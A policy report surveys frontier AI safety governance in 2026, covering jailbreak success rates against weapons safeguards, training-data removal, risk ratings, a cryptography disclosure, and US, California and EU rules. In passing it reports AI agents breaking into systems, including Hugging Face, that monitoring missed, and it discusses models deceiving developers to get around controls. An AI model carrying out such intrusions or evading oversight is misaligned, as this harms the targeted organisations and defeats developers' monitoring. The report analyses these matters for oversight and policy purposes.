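Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) lets readers compare developers' safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company that also runs Anthropic's contests, uses jailbreaks to ask models for help with chemical and biological weapons, and reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards.

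| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Small success rates add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success on biological weapons after 24 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra and after 11 with Gemini 4 Neon. The developer might close the account first, though, and a successful attempt may yield a wrong answer or only a fragment of what the attacker needs.

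How well safeguards hold up also depends on the attacker's skill. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a range of models, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. Only about a quarter of participants (1,179) succeeded at least once. An average success rate can therefore make safeguards look stronger than they are against the most skilled attackers.

### Removing hazardous training material

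Filters run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a model that anyone can download. The developer of an open-weight model can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

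Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but its predecessor had failed 67%. The new model lost only about a sixth of its improvement, probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removal might work better for biological weapons, where more of the dangerous knowledge is specialised. Someone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material, so a developer should test how much of the skill such training restores.

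Withholding or filtering a closed model therefore protects the public only for a limited time. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months. Given that gap, an open model would have been expected to match Mythos Preview's hacking skills in October or November 2026.

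Project Glasswing's partners therefore had about half a year to repair their software. Restricting a model is most useful if defenders use the delay, and patching software is easier to finish in six months than preparing for a new biological weapon. A developer that restricts a release should say what it expects others to do before open models catch up.

### Why Anthropic raised its alignment risk

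In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "very low" but admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security that would be unacceptable with more capable models. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The incidents were a good reason to raise the rating. Anthropic had discovered its models' break-ins only by searching old transcripts, which weakens two common arguments for low risk: that models rarely take such actions and that monitoring would catch them.

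The size of the change is harder to judge because Anthropic's policy does not define "low" or "very low", and the company has not always distinguished between them. The summary of its June system card calls the alignment risk "low", but the detailed assessment calls it "very low". Readers can therefore learn more from the reasons for a new rating than from the rating itself.

Anthropic did not broadly slow its development in response to the higher rating. The August report also disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release. Keeping the model inside the company prevents public misuse but does less to reduce the risk from misalignment, much of which comes from models that a company uses for its own work.

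### Judgement and commercial pressure

Critics object that developers make these decisions by judgement while under pressure to sell their models. Developers do rely on judgement, as Anthropic itself says. Fixed rules would still require someone to judge whether a model had reached a threshold, but they would make it harder to change the standard after seeing the results. Both Anthropic and OpenAI set out to rewrite their rules as their models neared the levels that would have required the strongest safeguards.

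The evidence on commercial pressure is mixed. Anthropic released Fable 5 while AISI was still testing its safeguards, after what AISI called "a compressed testing window". Anthropic replaced one of the new safeguards within two days of the launch. In November, it released Mythos 5.2 when, by its own account, it was close to its threshold for automated research.

But Anthropic gave up revenue by keeping Mythos Preview from the public, though its rules didn't require it to. It says it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, and accepted overly broad filters to do so. The hurry to release Fable 5 inconvenienced customers but may not have made the release more dangerous. Model 2 is weaker evidence of restraint, since a company may also hold back a model because it costs too much to run.

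Competition can also affect the standard a company uses. During the June dispute, Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly with a marginal risk argument, saying that its safeguards made the risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview is good evidence about how it made that decision, but it doesn't commit the company to similar restraint in future. Later decisions would depend less on the people who run the business if the board or the trust approved major releases beforehand and outside testers finished attacking the safeguards before launch. Anthropic already says it is working towards having outside reviewers finish with its Risk Reports before the board and the trust see them. Following the same order for releases would delay them somewhat and give competitors that extra time.

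## Working with governments and reporting results

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and how soon. Governments often hear first and in the most detail. Other developers hear less, and the public usually gets a summary in the model's system card. An early warning gives defenders time to act, but details that help them may also help attackers.

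### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST adopted to withstand quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

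The companies told the US government before the public and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". On 2 December, the NSA, the US code-breaking agency, and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks that day to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their involvement three days later.

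The usual way of disclosing a software flaw, which is to tell the software's maker and publish after a patch, would not have worked here because no single maker can patch a mathematical weakness in a method that millions of systems use. Each owner has to replace the method. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Governments can press many owners to move at once, which is a good reason to tell them early.

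Anthropic had been much more open in July, when no system in use was at risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Outsiders could check such work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the keys. For subtler results, a machine-checked proof helps, but a human expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. The public can't check the December findings in either way, because the companies are withholding their methods.

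They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". One anonymous source told Reuters that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). If the discovery led to that pause, the government may have known at least a month before the public did.

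Critics object most to the lack of detail about which algorithms are weak. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent cybersecurity expert, points out that neither NIST's statement of 3 December (NIST, 2026) nor the companies' statement names any. He fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and takes important systems offline. Bitcoin had already plunged during a week of seemingly mixed messages, when even security experts struggled to judge the threat (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

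Withholding the names may also have provided little protection. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use, and at least one cryptography engineer used that list to infer what the companies had broken. If such guesses are right, attackers know roughly where to look, while ordinary system owners still lack clear advice on what to replace first. The case for withholding the attack methods is much stronger, since a working attack would help attackers immediately and most owners don't need it to upgrade.

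The NSA may go further. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, and that the agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency disputed the reports of a pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

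A pause could also leave developers knowing less about their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test a model's cryptographic ability before release to learn what it can do. If the pause covers those tests, a developer might release a model without knowing it has a dangerous skill. Restricting access to the results would protect the secret and let the tests continue.

### Government testing programmes

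AISI can compare models from competing companies and publish its findings. It can also test models before their release, though this depends on developers' cooperation.

Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to their models before and after release. The two institutes also work together, for example on evaluating the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, but usually only after release.

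In August 2026, the White House completed a framework for testing whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of 2 June had set the deadline, and the tests are meant to take place before a model's wider release (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

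The government has other ways to intervene, such as the June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Agreed tests could make such decisions more predictable, but only if the government also says what result would lead it to act.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that replaced the term "AI" with "super intelligence".

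The accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. It originally had no dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed in early December to the following deadlines.

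| What each company must have | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal rules that set a minimum for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

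The deadlines let the public see whether a company has done what it promised, but a company can meet most of them without showing that its models are safe. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and an auditor hired in December will start before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so two companies could meet the same deadline with very different rules. Amazon and Microsoft, which have published frontier safety policies, are not among the six.

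### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act imposes legal duties on developers, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out in detail how to meet them. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

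| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties apply only if annual revenue also exceeds $500 million | Developers offering models with "systemic risk" in the EU. The Act presumes this risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| General policy | A public framework, reviewed every year | A framework for the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk |
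| At release | A public report that summarises catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | A report to the AI Office with evaluation results and the reasons for accepting the risk |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Required under the code, with exceptions for models similar to a safe one or when no qualified evaluator is available |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
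| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers | The European Commission can fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The operations are the individual calculations a computer performs during training. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ of them would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one. The penalties differ even more. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe and up to $1 million per violation in California. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those developers' duties began.

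SB 53 covers some risks that arise before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

California's law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so whether California could have required a report depends on how the state interprets that exception. The European code is clearer about such cases because it calls for a first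 report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

Neither set of rules appears to have required the cryptography announcement. Finding a weakness during a test is not one of California's reportable incidents, and the European report is not due until a model is on the market, which these models were not. This gap matters because a developer may discover its most important result months before it has anything to release.

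*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a detailed study of California's SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. California still has to decide how much detail a company's framework needs and how officials should sort incident reports. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification, since it requires companies to disclose whether outsiders tested a model but doesn't require outside testing. Ziosi and colleagues say the state needs stronger evaluators of its own and better information about serious incidents. Some of the study's contributors have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, but this recommendation would subject those companies to closer scrutiny.

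### What a useful public report contains

A useful report lets readers follow the reasoning from the threat to the decision. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers much of this for chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, a report should explain which threat a test addresses, how the developer built and scored it, how testers elicited the model's capabilities, how the model and people performed on the test, and what the developer concluded.

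Suppose a developer writes in a system card only that a model "scored 64% on an internal virology test and does not pose a significant risk". A better version would be: "The helpful-only version of the released model averaged 64% over ten runs on 200 private questions, with a 95% interval from 57% to 71%. Twelve virologists averaged 41% on the same questions. Before testing, we decided that a score above 60% would require a trial with novices, which we describe below." From the second version, readers learn that the test raised a concern and can check whether the developer followed its own plan.

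The developer should also report details that would not help someone build a weapon, including which version of the model it tested, what went wrong during the tests, any evidence against its conclusion, and whether it changed its threshold or scoring after seeing the results.

Developers can legitimately withhold test questions, successful attack methods, details of how they protect a model's weights, and weaknesses that others have not yet had time to fix. They should describe what kind of information they removed and why. SB 53 already requires this when a company redacts a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It also requires the company to keep the full version for five years. Readers would learn more if the report also said who outside the company had seen the full version and whether they agreed with its conclusion.

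By that standard, the cryptography statement gave the public the most urgent information: that a problem existed, how serious it was and what to do. It omitted which systems to fix first and whether anyone outside the companies and the government had checked the findings. The companies could add both without revealing an attack. Some secrets also lose their value over time, so a developer could commit to a date for reviewing what it has withheld.

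### Sharing between developers and between states

Developers can learn from one another's mistakes without exchanging trade secrets. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models to find problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse. A company has little reason to flatter a competitor, so the finding about o3 is more persuasive than the same claim from OpenAI. But the models were already public, so the exchange could not have stopped a dangerous release.

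Members of the Frontier Model Forum also agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works, because the exchanges are private. Public disclosure can serve the same purpose. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins it had missed.

Developers sometimes issue joint warnings. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned organisations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Such a letter reaches many people but contains little information about any particular model. A company deciding which machines to patch needs the more specific findings that developers share privately.

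Allied governments share more information with each other than rivals do. In June, intelligence bodies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that attacks using frontier AI may be months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. AI institutes from several countries have also run joint tests through an international network, which helps them find out whether they get different results from the same model.

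Wider talks have produced general commitments. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to cooperate on frontier AI risks. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Neither agreement set up inspections or penalties. Rival states could still share methods for containing a model or warnings that a model has escaped, since doing so reveals little about their own weapons or code-breaking. Results from tests of a model's code-breaking ability are much harder to share, because information that one country shares as a defensive warning may help another country attack.

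### Voluntary or binding rules

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that AI changes faster than legislation. Ziosi and colleagues call this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A law naming the best biology tests of 2024 would now require tests that nearly every frontier model passes. Companies also have much of the expertise, and they may speak more freely to officials who can't fine them. The US administration prefers voluntary rules. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

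The cryptography case gives this view some support, since two competitors reported a serious finding that neither California nor the EU appears to have required them to report. But they had strong reasons to report it, because the weaknesses threatened their own systems and an attack would have been a disaster for both. A developer would have less reason to volunteer a finding that would delay only its own product.

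The main argument for binding rules is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it would hurt its business. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, partly because its competitors had not made the same commitment. A law would reduce that problem by holding competitors to the same minimum requirements. It could also cover companies that make no voluntary commitments, and give officials a right to information they would otherwise have to negotiate for. A badly designed law could still add paperwork without making anyone safer, and a national law can't bind a developer that operates entirely in other countries.

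Legislation works best for setting who must report, by when, to whom and with what outside checks, because these rules don't become obsolete with each new model. Evaluators are better placed to choose the tests and revise them as models improve. The EU roughly follows this division, with duties set in its AI Act and technical detail in a code of practice that is easier to change.

Informal government pressure lacks some of the advantages of both voluntary cooperation and formal rules. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order, but researchers and the public can't read the request, challenge it or find out when it stops applying.
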